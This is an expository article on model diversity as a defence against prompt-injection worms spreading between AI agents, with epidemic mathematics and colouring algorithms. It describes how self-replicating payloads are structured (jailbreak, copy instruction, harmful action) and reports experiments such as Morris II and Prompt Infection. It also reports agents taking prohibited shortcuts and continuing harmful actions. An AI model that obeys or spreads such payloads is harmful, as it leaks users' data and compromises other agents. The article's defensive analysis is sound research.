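# Diversity of model configurations as a defence against prompt injections that spread between AI agents

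## How injected instructions spread between AI agents

Diversity of model configurations is a proposed defence against prompt injections that spread from one AI agent to another. A prompt injection is text placed in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent obey it as an instruction. Some injections also make the agent copy the text into its own messages or files, where other agents will read it, so an injection in a single email can reach many agents. To defend against this, an operator gives the agents different models, prompts or software, in the hope that an injection that works on one agent will fail on the next.

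### Agents and their configurations

An AI agent is a large language model run in software that lets it use tools, keep files and exchange messages. A bare language model takes one input and returns one output. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that keeps its state over many turns, plans sequences of actions, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, supplies the tools, memory and permissions and determines how messages reach the model. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) divides an agent into four modules: profile, memory, planning and action. Two products can run on the same model and still differ in any of these modules.

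An agent's configuration is everything that determines how it reacts to a text: its model, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), harness, memory and permissions. A population of agents is uniform if it has one configuration, as when a company runs five hundred copies of one assistant, and mixed if it has two or more. An experiment in *Cowpox* (2025) used a mixed population, in which each agent was randomly assigned one of two models and one of two encoders, the components that a memory search uses to compare stored items.

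### Why models obey text that they should only read

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the email or web page it is working on as a single text, which it continues by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explained that nothing in this process marks which parts of the text are instructions and which are data. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so, even though the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system.

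Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by passing user input separately from commands, so that the database never runs it. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix. Training a model to prefer its developer's instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't enforce a boundary between instructions and data.

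Messages between agents can also carry injections. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a six-agent system for analysing financial documents whose system prompts told the agents to reject unauthorised requests. Injections in messages between agents succeeded in 31% of attempts, based on the most vulnerable of three models for each type of attack. Paul and Nandy attribute this to genuine and injected messages arriving through the same text channel. Models may also be more likely to follow an injection when it comes from another agent. *When Child Inherits* (2026) cites evidence that models which resist a direct injection can comply when another agent makes the identical request.

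The probability that an injection works depends on the model configuration. Diversity as a defence relies on this probability varying between configurations.

### One payload, step by step

The payload is the whole injected text. The definition that Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) later settled on in *Here Comes The AI Worm* gives a self-replicating injection three parts: a jailbreak, which gets the model to put the attacker's instructions above its own; an instruction to repeat the text in the output; and an instruction to do the harm the attacker wants. They describe a self-replicating prompt as code that makes a model output more code, whereas an ordinary prompt makes it output data. They liken this to SQL injection, an analogy that David C warns against because it suggests that a complete fix exists.

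Suppose an AI assistant drafts email replies for its owner, and an email containing injected instructions arrives in the inbox. The instructions spread to another agent only if five things happen.

1. The agent reads it. The harness has to put the email before the model, so an assistant that handles only mail from colleagues never meets a payload from a stranger.
2. The agent adopts it, meaning that the model takes the payload as an instruction. Models differ here through their training, and agents on the same model differ through their prompts. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) builds a defence on this step: the harness assembles the prompt in a randomised way, and the attacker can no longer predict the structure that the payload has to break out of.
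3. The agent stores it. Chu describes attacks in which an agent writes an instruction into long-term memory during one session and acts on it weeks later, while the logs of both sessions look routine. A harness that clears its memory, or whose search brings up other entries, breaks the cycle here.
4. The agent reproduces it, completely enough for the copy to work. Some models follow the instruction and garble the text, and a harness can cut a long message short.
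5. Another agent reads the copy. The first agent needs permission to send messages or to write to a shared file; the attacker needs no access to the channel, because, as Chu points out, the compromised agent relays the payload through its normal interface.

These steps make up one hop, though their order can vary. Many email assistants store every message when it arrives, and the model processes the payload only when a later search retrieves it.

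### Morris II: spread through email assistants

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi described the first worm of this kind in March 2024 and named it Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread over the internet in 1988. They built their own email assistant using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents, here past emails, and adds the most relevant ones to the model's prompt. The attacker can only send an email, and doesn't know which model or search software the assistant uses, or what the mailbox contains.

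In the main variant, the message carrying the payload stays in the store, and the search may retrieve it as relevant when someone else sends a new email. The model then writes a reply that contains private details from other emails and a copy of the payload, and the correspondent's assistant stores that reply. A second variant hides the prompt in an image and makes the application forward the message immediately.

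The first tests used 50 real emails from one author's account and varied how many stored emails the assistant gave the model. With Gemini Pro and 5 to 15 emails, the model copied the payload and leaked data every time, but the assistant's search found the poisoned message in only 5–10% of cases, so the payload reached one new host for every 10 to 20 emails received. With 20 to 30 emails, the search found the message in 20–60% of cases and copying succeeded in 40–80%, which raised the rate to one new host for every two to five emails. With 35 or more, the search nearly always found the message at the upper end of the range, but copying fell to 0–30%, and the rate dropped back to about one new host for every ten emails. Developers would normally choose the number of emails for the quality of the replies, but this one harness setting changed the speed of spread several times over with the same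 model.

Cohen and colleagues repeated the work on a larger scale, with 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails researchers often use. The search component again made a large difference. When the assistant retrieved 60% of the stored emails, Google's embedding model (which turns text into numbers for comparison) found the poisoned email in 57.1% of cases, while a small open model found it in 19.9%. The payload passed all the steps about one time in five when Gemini 1.5 Flash had 20 emails in context.

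They also followed the payload along chains of 20 hops, assuming that the search found it at each hop. Copying and data theft together succeeded more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, the rate was between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails the model was given. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it stayed near 100% throughout. On Gemini 1.5 Pro it fell to 64% by the twentieth hop, or about 98% per hop if the loss rate was constant. These figures are low estimates because a copy counted only if it matched the original exactly.

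*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the version published at a computer security conference, renames the worm RAGworm and reports that each compromised client compromised 20 more within the first one to three days. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that these laboratory experiments establish feasibility but do not document a worm spreading through public email. It also narrows the term "zero-click" to mean that the recipient need not open anything, though the application must still index, retrieve and process the message automatically.

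### Prompt Infection: spread by direct messages

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied the same mechanism in systems whose agents write to each other directly. In the first setting, one agent reads a PDF, an email or a web page, and further agents, such as a strategist, a summariser, an editor and a writer, work on the result in turn. Lee and Tiwari planted the payload in the document and compared it with an injection that has the first agent pass on a single command, with no instruction to copy it further.

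When every agent saw the full message history, the self-replicating injection was better than the simple one at spreading scams, malware links and manipulated content. Its success rate was 13.92% higher on GPT-4o and 209% higher on GPT-3.5 Turbo. For data theft, the simple injection did better as the chains grew longer, by 8.48% on average. Lee and Tiwari think this is probably because agents have more chances to make mistakes when they must copy a long text while also carrying out a multi-stage theft. Self-replication mattered most when each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, because the simple injection then struggled to spread past two agents.

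GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 tended to stop the payload at different steps. Among the self-replicating attacks that failed, GPT-4o had ignored the payload in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 9%. GPT-3.5 more often did nothing, ran into an error or produced an incomplete copy. But once GPT-4o had adopted the payload, it carried out the instructions more precisely, so it was not the safer model. Full results exist only for these two OpenAI models.

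The second setting was a simulated town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. The researchers infected one agent at the start. The payload reached every agent by turn 4.7 on average in the town of ten, and by turn 6.3 in the town of twenty. But the payload didn't stay in memory on its own. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen by recency, relevance and an importance score that a model assigned. GPT-4o gave the plain payload 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns. The payload spread through whole towns only when an added line, addressed to the scoring model, raised its score to 10. A different rule for choosing memories might have stopped the infection without a change of model.

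Injected instructions can also spread through git repositories, the shared archives where programmers keep the versions of their code. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 incidents, includes AgentHopper, a demonstration worm that moved between coding assistants this way.

### The diversity proposal

Suppose three agents stand in a line and the two at the ends can reach each other only through the one in the middle. If all three have the same configuration, a payload that takes over the first will probably take over the rest. If the payload fails on the middle agent's configuration, the third agent is not compromised, although it is as vulnerable as the first. The proposal applies this reasoning to whole networks. When a payload works on only some configurations, agents with other configurations block its path, and enough of them in the right places would keep an outbreak small.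 Chu states the premise in terms of model families, saying that a payload written for one family may not transfer to others.

Morris II gives some reason to doubt how often an injection that works on one model will fail on another. The same text worked on both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and both reproduced it word for word. Cohen and colleagues ran each 20-hop chain on a single model, so they did not test a chain that alternated between the two, but the text would probably have spread through one as well.

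An agent can also resist a payload and still pass it on. The Morris II assistant stores incoming emails regardless of how its model would respond to them. An agent that ignores an instruction may also quote it in a reply or leave it in a shared history, where a more susceptible agent can read it. Lee and Tiwari say their attack could get past an agent it had failed to compromise because the agents shared a history. To block a path, an agent must therefore also keep the payload out of its own output.

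The proposal also assumes that the attacker's text stays more or less fixed. Conventional computer worms carry exploits chosen in advance and fail on targets that differ from what their makers expected, so diversity helps stop them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) presents a prototype, confined to a closed virtual network, in which a language model examines each target and devises an attack for it. Diversity would probably protect much less against such worms.

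Using several models to improve answers is different from using them to stop injections from spreading. In voting, the models answer the same question and the most common answer is chosen. In debate, they read one another's answers and revise their own. Both methods try to cancel out mistakes that the models do not share. When diversity is used as a barrier, the agents may all be doing different jobs, and its success depends on whether text written by one agent can take over the agent that reads it. Debate can weaken this barrier because each round gives the agents more of one another's text to read, and *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) cites findings that debate between agents amplifies structured jailbreaks. Voters that never see each other's answers pass nothing on, and they can outvote a compromised member, but that member stays compromised and the attacker keeps whatever access its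 tools and files provide.

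## The mathematics of spread in a mixed network

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number R to describe the early course of an outbreak. R is the average number of others that one infected individual infects while nearly everyone else is uninfected. An outbreak can grow if R is above 1, because each generation of infections tends to be larger than the last, and it dies out if R is below 1. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured R in outbreaks among language-model agents. Agents infected in the first 15 time steps infected 1.66 others on average, while those infected later infected 0.79, because fewer uninfected agents remained. To stop an outbreak, diversity has to bring the early value below 1.

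In a uniform population, R = ks, where s is the probability of transmission between two agents with the shared configuration and k is the infected agent's number of fresh contacts. Fresh contacts are agents that read its output and have not yet received the payload. This excludes the agent that infected it, so an agent with six correspondents has five fresh contacts.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, ran a small test of how the number of contacts affects spread, using false claims instead of injections. They placed six copies of grok-4.3 in networks where each copy had two, four or five neighbours. A false claim that started with one copy passed directly to an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours, respectively. In all three networks, a third of the exposed neighbours adopted the claim, so the increase came entirely from the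 extra contacts. According to their theory, more contacts raise R only if the sender writes as much to each contact as before. If it divides a fixed amount of communication among them, every link weakens and R stays the same.

### From one probability to a table

A mixed population needs a separate transmission probability for each ordered pair of configurations. Let T(a,b) be the probability that an infected agent of configuration a infects a neighbour of configuration b. Two configurations require four probabilities, and five require 25. T(a,b) can differ from T(b,a) because a model that is harder to take over may also copy the payload better, as GPT-4o did compared with GPT-3.5. Allard, Noël and colleagues (2008), in *Heterogeneous Bond Percolation on Multitype Networks with an Application to Epidemic Dynamics*, worked out the outbreak threshold for such networks, including those where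 T(a,b) and T(b,a) differ.

Calculating R from T requires multiplying each entry of T by the number of contacts it applies to. If an infected agent of configuration a has on average n(a,b) fresh contacts of configuration b, it infects on average M(a,b) = n(a,b) × T(a,b) of them. Epidemiologists call M the next-generation matrix. *Mathematical epidemiology* explains that when groups differ in susceptibility, the infections in each group have to be followed separately, because counting the cases that one individual causes doesn't yield R.

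Suppose the outbreak starts with one agent of configuration a. The next generation contains, on average, M(a,a) agents of configuration a and M(a,b) of configuration b. Each of those infects others according to its own row of the table, which gives the generation after that. In most networks the proportions of the configurations settle after a few generations, and from then on each generation is larger or smaller than the last by a constant factor. That factor is the largest eigenvalue of M, and it is the R of the mixed population. The outbreak can grow if it exceeds 1. For two configurations, the formula in *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* (2025) gives

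R = ½ [ M(a,a) + M(b,b) + √( (M(a,a) − M(b,b))² + 4 M(a,b) M(b,a) ) ].

The formula becomes simpler if two configurations alternate, so that every contact of an a is a b and every contact of a b is an a. M(a,a) and M(b,b) are then zero, and R = k√(T(a,b) T(b,a)), so a low probability of transmission in one direction can offset a high one in the other. If k = 5, T(a,b) = 0.6 and T(b,a) = 0.05, an infected a infects three b's on average, but each infected b infects only 0.25 a's. Two generations turn one infected a into 0.75 infected a's, so R is √0.75, or about 0.87, and the outbreak dies out. Using the plain average of the two probabilities would give an R of about 1.6, which wrongly implies that the outbreak would grow.

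In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) at Tencent's Zhuque Lab apply the same construction to AI agents. Each entry in their matrix is the rate at which an infected agent of one model family sends material to agents of another, multiplied by the average time the sender stays infected and by the probability that the recipient adopts what it reads. They did not measure R, which they say would require experiments on whole clusters of agents.

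The number of fresh contacts, k, can be much larger than the average number of links per agent, because a payload is more likely to reach agents with many links. For randomly connected networks, *Assessing Percolation Threshold Based on High-Order Non-Backtracking Matrices* (2016) gives the threshold transmission probability as approximately ⟨d⟩/(⟨d²⟩ − ⟨d⟩), where ⟨d⟩ is the mean number of links and ⟨d²⟩ is the mean of the squared number. The inverse of this fraction is k. If 90 agents have two links each and ten have 20, the mean is 3.8 links but k is about 10.5, so an outbreak can grow with a transmission probability of just under 10%. Outbreaks among real agents can also be very uneven. The three largest spreaders described in *Share-Borne AI Virus* directly infected 19, 16 and 12 agents.

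An operator with a map of the network can calculate the threshold more accurately than this approximation does. *Percolation on sparse networks* (2014) computes it from a matrix that includes every onward link but excludes the link straight back to the sender. The result is exact if the network has no short loops. Otherwise it is a lower bound, so it can overstate the risk of spread but not understate it. On a test network with random links, this method gave the correct threshold of 0.200. The ordinary table of links gave 0.161 because it also counts routes back to agents that are already infected.

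### Random assignment and full colouring

Suppose that each agent has k fresh contacts, that q configurations are equally common, and that the transmission probability is s between agents of the same configuration and c between agents of different ones. If the operator assigns configurations at random, an infected agent has on average k/q contacts that share its configuration and k(1 − 1/q) that don't. Every configuration is in the same position, so the largest eigenvalue is simply the total number of infections that one agent causes:

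R = k[s/q + (1 − 1/q)c].

Under full colouring, where no two connected agents share a configuration, the first term is zero and R = kc. The table below gives R for k = 5 and s = 0.8. These values illustrate the formulas and do not come from measurements.

| Assignment | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform population | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Two configurations at random | 2.0 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
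| Five configurations at random | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Full colouring | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With five configurations and no crossing between them, random assignment is enough. At c = 0.1, random assignment with five configurations falls just short, and the operator would need eight to get R below 1. Full colouring achieves this with two if the network can be two-coloured. Colouring therefore needs fewer configurations, which matters when only a few suitable models exist. At c = 0.3 neither method works. Adding configurations under random assignment brings R closer to kc but never below it, so colouring stops growth only if c is below 1/k, which is 0.2 here.

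Models of crop disease have the same floor. *How to develop smarter host mixtures to control plant disease?* (Mikaberidze, McDonald and Bonhoeffer, 2014) models fields sown with a mixture of varieties, in which each strain of a disease infects its preferred variety at one rate and all others at a lower rate. Adding varieties reduces the infections that depend on a preferred host, eventually to nothing, but leaves the others unchanged. If a strain can sustain itself on varieties it doesn't prefer, no number of varieties will eradicate it. In one example, reducing disease to 5% took nine varieties when strains could infect only their preferred host, and 16 when they could sometimes infect others.

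The size of R matters even when it stays on the same side of 1. When R is below 1 and all configurations behave alike, Wu and colleagues' formula for the expected size of a cascade reduces to 1/(1 − R) agents, including the first. That gives an average of five infected agents at R = 0.8 and two at R = 0.5. When R is above 1, an outbreak can still die out by chance in its first few hops. If contacts become infected independently of one another, a single introduction at c = 0.3 dies out about 11% of the time with five random configurations and 32% with full colouring, compared with less than 0.1% in the uniform population.

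The result R = kc depends on an assumption that favours colouring, namely that every agent is most dangerous to agents with its own configuration, whichever configuration the attacker targeted. This might be true if each model rewrote the payload to suit models like itself. But suppose the payload is fixed and written for configuration A, so that it infects any A with probability 0.8 and any other agent with probability c, whoever sends it. After crossing from an A to a B, it can infect the next A with probability 0.8. With two alternating configurations, R becomes k√(sc), which at c = 0.1 is 1.4 instead of 0.5, so the outbreak can grow. With five configurations, and contacts spread evenly over the other four, colouring gives an R of 0.9 at c = 0.1 and 1.9 at c = 0.3. Random assignment gives 1.2 and 2.0, so the advantage of colouring is smaller than R = kc would imply. For a fixed payload,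 keeping c below 1/k is necessary to prevent an outbreak but may not be sufficient.

### Networks that are hard to colour

The benefit of colouring also depends on the shape of the network and on how many configurations the payload works on. In a ring of 12 agents, each exchanges messages with its two neighbours. Suppose the operator assigns three configurations in the repeating order ABC. A payload that works on A and B can take over one A and the B beside it, and then meets a C on both sides. It infects at most two agents, as long as the C's don't quote it onward. If the operator had alternated A and B instead, the network would still count as fully coloured, since no neighbours match, but the same payload could infect all 12 agents.

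Where each model is placed matters as much as the proportions. If the ring has four A's in a row, then four B's, then four C's, the proportions are the same as in the ABC ring, but the payload that works on A and B can spread to eight agents. An operator who gives each department its own model would produce a similar arrangement.

The ABC ring protects only against spread from agent to agent. Eight of its 12 agents remain vulnerable, and an attacker who can email all of them directly doesn't need the payload to spread. Colouring is therefore most useful when only a few agents read text from outside.

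Some networks need more configurations than an operator can supply. A network's chromatic number is the smallest number of configurations, or colours, that lets every agent differ from its neighbours. *A Diversity-based Substation Cyber Defense Strategy utilizing Coloring Games* (2018) applies this concept to software in electricity substations. A chain of agents, or one coordinator that writes to 30 workers that never write to each other, has a chromatic number of two. A group of n agents that all read each other's messages has a chromatic number of n. Ten agents in a shared chat would therefore need ten configurations, and if the operator has only three, at least four agents must share one.

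The coordinator with 30 workers can be coloured with two configurations, but a payload that works on both still reaches every agent in two hops. A network with a low chromatic number needs few configurations, so the attacker also has fewer to defeat.

Colouring also requires the operator to know which agents can reach which others. Wu and colleagues audited 14 deployments of public systems for testing agents and found connections between runs that were meant to be separate. In one test, they ran two containers (isolated software environments) with the default settings of the coding agent mini-SWE-agent. Using only the agent's ordinary means of running commands, they started a small service in one container and read a file from it in the other. They supplied the address themselves, so the test shows that the route existed but not whether an agent would find it. A colouring based on the intended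 network would have treated the two agents as unconnected and might have given them the same configuration.

### Frequent small outbreaks and rare total ones

Diversity by itself does not reduce the average number of vulnerable agents. Suppose a new payload has a 20% chance of working on any given configuration, independently of the others. In a uniform population, there is a 20% chance that every agent is vulnerable and an 80% chance that none is. If the operator divides the agents equally among five configurations, the expected vulnerable share is still 20%, but the chance that at least one configuration is vulnerable rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), and the chance that all five are vulnerable falls to 0.03% (0.2⁵). The most likely outcome, at 41%, is that exactly one configuration is vulnerable.

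Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how damage grows with the number of compromised agents. A company whose agents handle separate customer accounts may cope with losing a fifth of its agents for a day but not all of them, so diversity acts as insurance. But if every agent can read a shared database, the attacker needs to compromise only one, and using five configurations more than triples the chance of that happening.

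The 0.03% figure depends heavily on independence. Suppose one payload in ten works on every configuration, and each of the other nine has about an 11% chance of working on any given configuration, which keeps the overall rate at 20%. The chance that all five configurations are vulnerable is then 10%, about 300 times higher. Models with similar training data and similar safety training could easily share weaknesses in this way.

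Shared weaknesses can also distort R. Suppose that payloads cross between configurations with an average probability of 0.1 and k is 5. Full colouring then seems to give a safe R of 0.5. But if one payload in eight infects every configuration with probability 0.8 and the rest never cross, the average is still 0.1, while that one payload has an R of 4, the same as in a uniform population. The table T therefore has to describe one payload at a time, because an average over many payloads can hide the dangerous ones.

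If an attacker can try ten independent payloads, each with a 20% chance of working on a given configuration, the chance that at least one works on a uniform population is 89%. The chance that at least one of them works on all five configurations is only 0.3%. But the attacker could put all ten into one message. If they don't interfere with each other, the chance that the message contains a working payload for every configuration is 57%. That figure would probably be lower in practice, because longer payloads are harder to copy faithfully, as Lee and Tiwari's results on data theft suggest. Still, diversity hinders the attacker much less if payloads can be combined.

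### When one configuration is known to be best

If an operator knows which configuration resists a payload best, using it everywhere limits the spread more than any mixture. For example, if a fixed payload infects A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.02, regardless of the sender, and k is 5, a population of A's has an R of 4 and a population of B's has an R of 0.1. Mixing them half and half at random gives the average, 2.05. Alternating them gives 5√(0.8 × 0.02), or about 0.63, which is low enough to stop growth but still about six times the R of using only B.

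Mikaberidze and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a single disease in a field of two varieties. The amount of disease falls linearly as the share of the more resistant variety rises, so a field of only that variety has the least disease. They cite an experiment with barley mildew that showed this pattern. *Host–parasite genotypic interactions in the honey bee* likewise states that infection is lowest in populations made up entirely of resistant individuals, if the parasite does not vary.

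In the crop model, a mixture has less total disease than either variety alone when there are several strains and each does better on a different variety. If a farmer planted one variety everywhere, the strain that does best on it would take over, whereas in a mixture each strain has fewer of the hosts it does best on. Field results are broadly favourable. Mikaberidze and colleagues cite an analysis of 161 wheat mixtures, of which 83% had less stripe rust than the average of their varieties grown separately. A mixture can beat that average more easily than it can beat the best single variety, and the comparison with the best is the one that matters to an operator choosing a model.

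Evidence from outside agriculture also suggests that the benefit of diversity depends on how specialised the parasite is. Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, re-analysed 211 results on genetic diversity and the success of parasites. The usual finding, that less diverse populations suffer larger epidemics, seemed to apply only to parasites that infect a single species. By analogy, diversity should help against injections that exploit the quirks of one model but do little against those that work on most models.

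For AI agents, the argument for using only the best configuration assumes that the operator knows how the configurations rank and that the ranking won't change. But an operator can test models only against existing payloads. Once everyone uses the most resistant model, attackers have a strong incentive to develop payloads for it, and a payload that works on one agent is likely to work on the rest. A mixture makes most sense when the operator can't predict which configuration will be most vulnerable to the next payload. If one model is clearly weaker than the others against nearly every payload, adding it for variety makes the network less safe.

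### Payloads that change and agents that recover

In the model that Wu and colleagues propose, a "mutation" starts an outbreak when an agent on an ordinary task takes a prohibited shortcut that nobody suggested to it. Other agents then pick up the strategy. With a prompt injection, the attacker supplies the first case instead. If a mutation occurs once in 10,000 decisions, a system that makes 10,000 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one. The mutation rate affects how often outbreaks start but not R, so making agents less likely to misbehave on their own does not limit how far the behaviour spreads afterwards.

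The mathematical model has no term for a payload that changes from hop to hop, but it allows for incomplete copies. The probability of adoption depends on how much of the payload arrives, where it breaks off and whether it includes a complete tool command. Wu and colleagues tested this part of the mathematical model with a benchmark of 20 tasks. They had a Qwen model with weakened safeguards begin a harmful action, then gave the unfinished history to four models, including the same Qwen model, as if it were their own work, and told them to continue. The four models carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. A DeepSeek model did so in 85% of cases with the complete history and in none when the history stopped a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. With a GLM model, all six harmful results from shortened histories came from the 22 cases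 in which a complete tool command had survived.

Since the sender was always the same model, these results resemble one row of the table T. All four values are well above the 0.2 that colouring could tolerate with five fresh contacts. However, they aren't transmission probabilities, because Wu and colleagues measured whether the recipient carried out a harmful action, not whether it passed the material on. The shortened histories suggest that copying errors need not weaken a payload gradually. Losing much of its inessential content may make little difference, but losing one essential part can stop it.

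A payload that did change as it spread would alter the entries of T during the outbreak. In the earlier example of full colouring, a variant that raised c from 0.1 to 0.3 would raise R from 0.5 to 1.5. Colouring might favour such variants, because every hop in a coloured network leads to a different configuration and only versions that can cross continue to spread. But with R at 0.5, an outbreak reaches only two agents on average, so a useful change has few chances to appear. The danger is greater when R is only slightly below 1, because outbreaks are larger.

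Recovery lowers R by shortening the time an agent can infect others. In the matrix used by Wu and colleagues, halving the average length of an infection halves R. Their model counts an agent as recovered when it corrects itself or when an operator resets or isolates it. Recovery gives no lasting immunity, so a reset agent is just as vulnerable as before. Agents may seldom recover unaided. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a similar model to factual errors spreading among language-model agents and estimated that between 0% and 2.5% of affected agents recovered per round, depending on the network.

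*AgentWorm* (2026) projects how an infection spreads when recovery depends on operators. It assumes a uniform population in which each agent has five active connections per cycle, and uses infection rates from its own experiments. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, R is between 21 and 32. Even if they clean half of them every cycle, the infection settles at 37–58% of the population, because cleaned agents get reinfected.

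The same formula applies to the coloured network with c = 0.1, where one infected agent infects 0.5 others per cycle. If operators clean half of the infected agents each cycle, the infection disappears, whereas in a uniform population with s = 0.8 it would settle at 57% of agents. If they clean only 5%, it settles at 87% in the coloured network and 97% in the uniform one. An agent that stays infected for 20 cycles has many chances to infect each neighbour, and just three attempts at 10% each give a 27% chance of infection, which is above the threshold of 20%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If a model that resists a text once will always resist it, repeated attempts don't help the attacker, and colouring protects the network much better than these figures suggest.

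## Colouring algorithms and worm simulations in computer networks

Computer scientists first studied colouring as a defence against worms in ordinary software. A conventional worm carries an exploit, an input that takes control of a machine through a defect in one of its programs. Machines that run the same program share its defects, so an attacker can use a single exploit on all of them. Critics call this uniformity a software monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop. *Surviving Internet Catastrophes*, by Junqueira, Bhagwan and colleagues, traces these catastrophes to vulnerabilities that many machines share. Reid (2004) quoted a participant in a discussion among network operators who cited market shares of 97% for Microsoft in operating systems and 86% for Cisco in routers.

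If half the machines ran a different program, the attacker would need another exploit to reach them. But an organisation can't give every machine its own program. O'Donnell points out in *Security through network-wide diversity assignment* that, for business and technical reasons, few distinct software packages do the same job. Colouring algorithms are designed to get as much protection as possible from those few.

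### Choosing software by looking at the neighbours

O'Donnell and Sethu (2004), in *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, assumed that every machine had several interchangeable packages available, and asked which one it should use. They wanted to prevent an attacker who controlled one machine from using a single attack to take over its neighbours and, through them, the rest of the network. Their algorithms are distributed, so each machine chooses its own package without a central planner. According to Caballero, Kampouris and colleagues (2007), in *Would Diversity Really Increase the Robustness of the Routing Infrastructure*, machines in this scheme make that choice during operation. An AI agent could do the same if its harness can call several models.

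A later method shows how such an algorithm works in detail. In Garcia-Lebron, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Node Diversification in Complex Networks by Decentralized Coloring*, the procedure has four steps:

1. Every machine starts with a package chosen at random.
2. The algorithm picks one machine at random and checks which packages its neighbours run.
3. If no neighbour runs the same package, the machine keeps its own. Otherwise it switches to the package that gives the lowest conflict score, and breaks ties at random.
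4. The algorithm repeats this with other machines until the number of matching links settles.

The conflict score of a machine u is

L(u) = Σ d(v)^β,

where the sum includes every neighbour v that runs the same package as u, d(v) is the number of links that v has, and β is a setting. With β = 0, the score is simply the number of matching neighbours. With β = 1, a match with a well-connected neighbour counts for more. Suppose a machine has three neighbours that run package A, one that runs B and one that runs C. With β = 0, B and C are equally good choices, since each produces one match. If the neighbour with B has 40 links and the neighbour with C has three, β = 1 makes the machine choose C, because a worm that reached the neighbour with 40 links could spread much further.

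Attackers can manipulate algorithms that rely on information from neighbours. Suppose there are two software packages, A and B, and an attacker with an exploit for A controls a machine that falsely reports running B. Neighbours programmed to run different software from that machine will switch to A, which the attacker can exploit. O'Donnell and Sethu analysed how well their algorithms tolerated attack, and compared them in simulations on a network built from their university's email logs. Hybrids that combined several assignment strategies tolerated attack better than any single strategy.

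One plausible reason is that an attacker can't mislead every part of a hybrid in the same way. For example, a machine that chooses at random ignores false reports, although it will match its neighbours more often. O'Donnell describes a trade-off between the quality of an assignment and the algorithm's tolerance of attack, and concludes that the assignment mechanism needs diversity too. For AI agents, having outside software assign the models would probably be safer, since a compromised agent could misreport which model it runs.

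### How far one exploit could spread

O'Donnell and Sethu (2005), in *Software Diversity as a Defense against Viral Propagation*, measured the benefit of software diversity using the epidemic threshold, the rate of infection relative to the rate of recovery above which a worm can persist in a network. They used a map of routes in the IPv6 internet backbone and an artificial random network. Assigning software packages at random raised the threshold, and assigning them with an algorithm raised it further.

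In a network where every machine has six neighbours, assigning two packages at random leaves each machine with an average of three links that a worm can use. This raises the threshold but doesn't double it, because by chance some machines still run the same package as five or six of their neighbours, and a worm can survive in clusters of these machines. A colouring algorithm can remove more of the matching links than random assignment does and break up the clusters.

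Garcia-Lebron and colleagues measured the largest group of machines joined by links between identical packages, which is the most machines that a single exploit could reach from one infected machine. They also measured the share of links that join identical packages, but they did not simulate a worm. A low share does not rule out a large group. In a network with 5,451 links, 99 matching links, less than 2% of the total, could connect 100 machines in a chain.

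The artificial networks had 1,000 machines each. In one, the links were spread fairly evenly and averaged 15 per machine. The other averaged about 12, but a few machines had far more. With ten packages to assign, the algorithm removed nearly all links between machines running the same package in both networks. Assigning ten packages at random would leave each machine in the evenly linked network with an average of about 1.5 neighbours running the same package. The standard theory of random networks then predicts connected groups of nearly 60 machines, out of the roughly 100 running each package. Giving extra weight to well-connected neighbours helped only in the network with a few highly connected machines, and only when there were enough packages.

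The algorithm was also tested on a real email network of 1,133 people at the University Rovira i Virgili, who had 9.6 contacts on average and 71 at most. A few software packages were enough to break the network into small groups, and the algorithm did much better than assigning packages at random.

Networks made up of tight communities were harder to diversify. When Garcia-Lebron and colleagues divided 1,000 machines into two groups and moved links from between the groups to within them, more links joined matching machines and the largest connected group grew, even though machines still averaged ten links each. This matters for AI agents that work in teams, because a team whose members all read the same chat is a very tight community.

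Geography also constrains sensor networks, since a sensor can contact only those within radio range. *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks* (Zhang, Cho and colleagues, 2020) cites 2008 work by Yang and colleagues on worms that spread between sensors. Yang and colleagues used percolation theory to decide how to assign a limited number of software versions to the sensors. The theory, first developed to explain how liquid seeps through porous material, describes when many local connections join into a path across a whole network.

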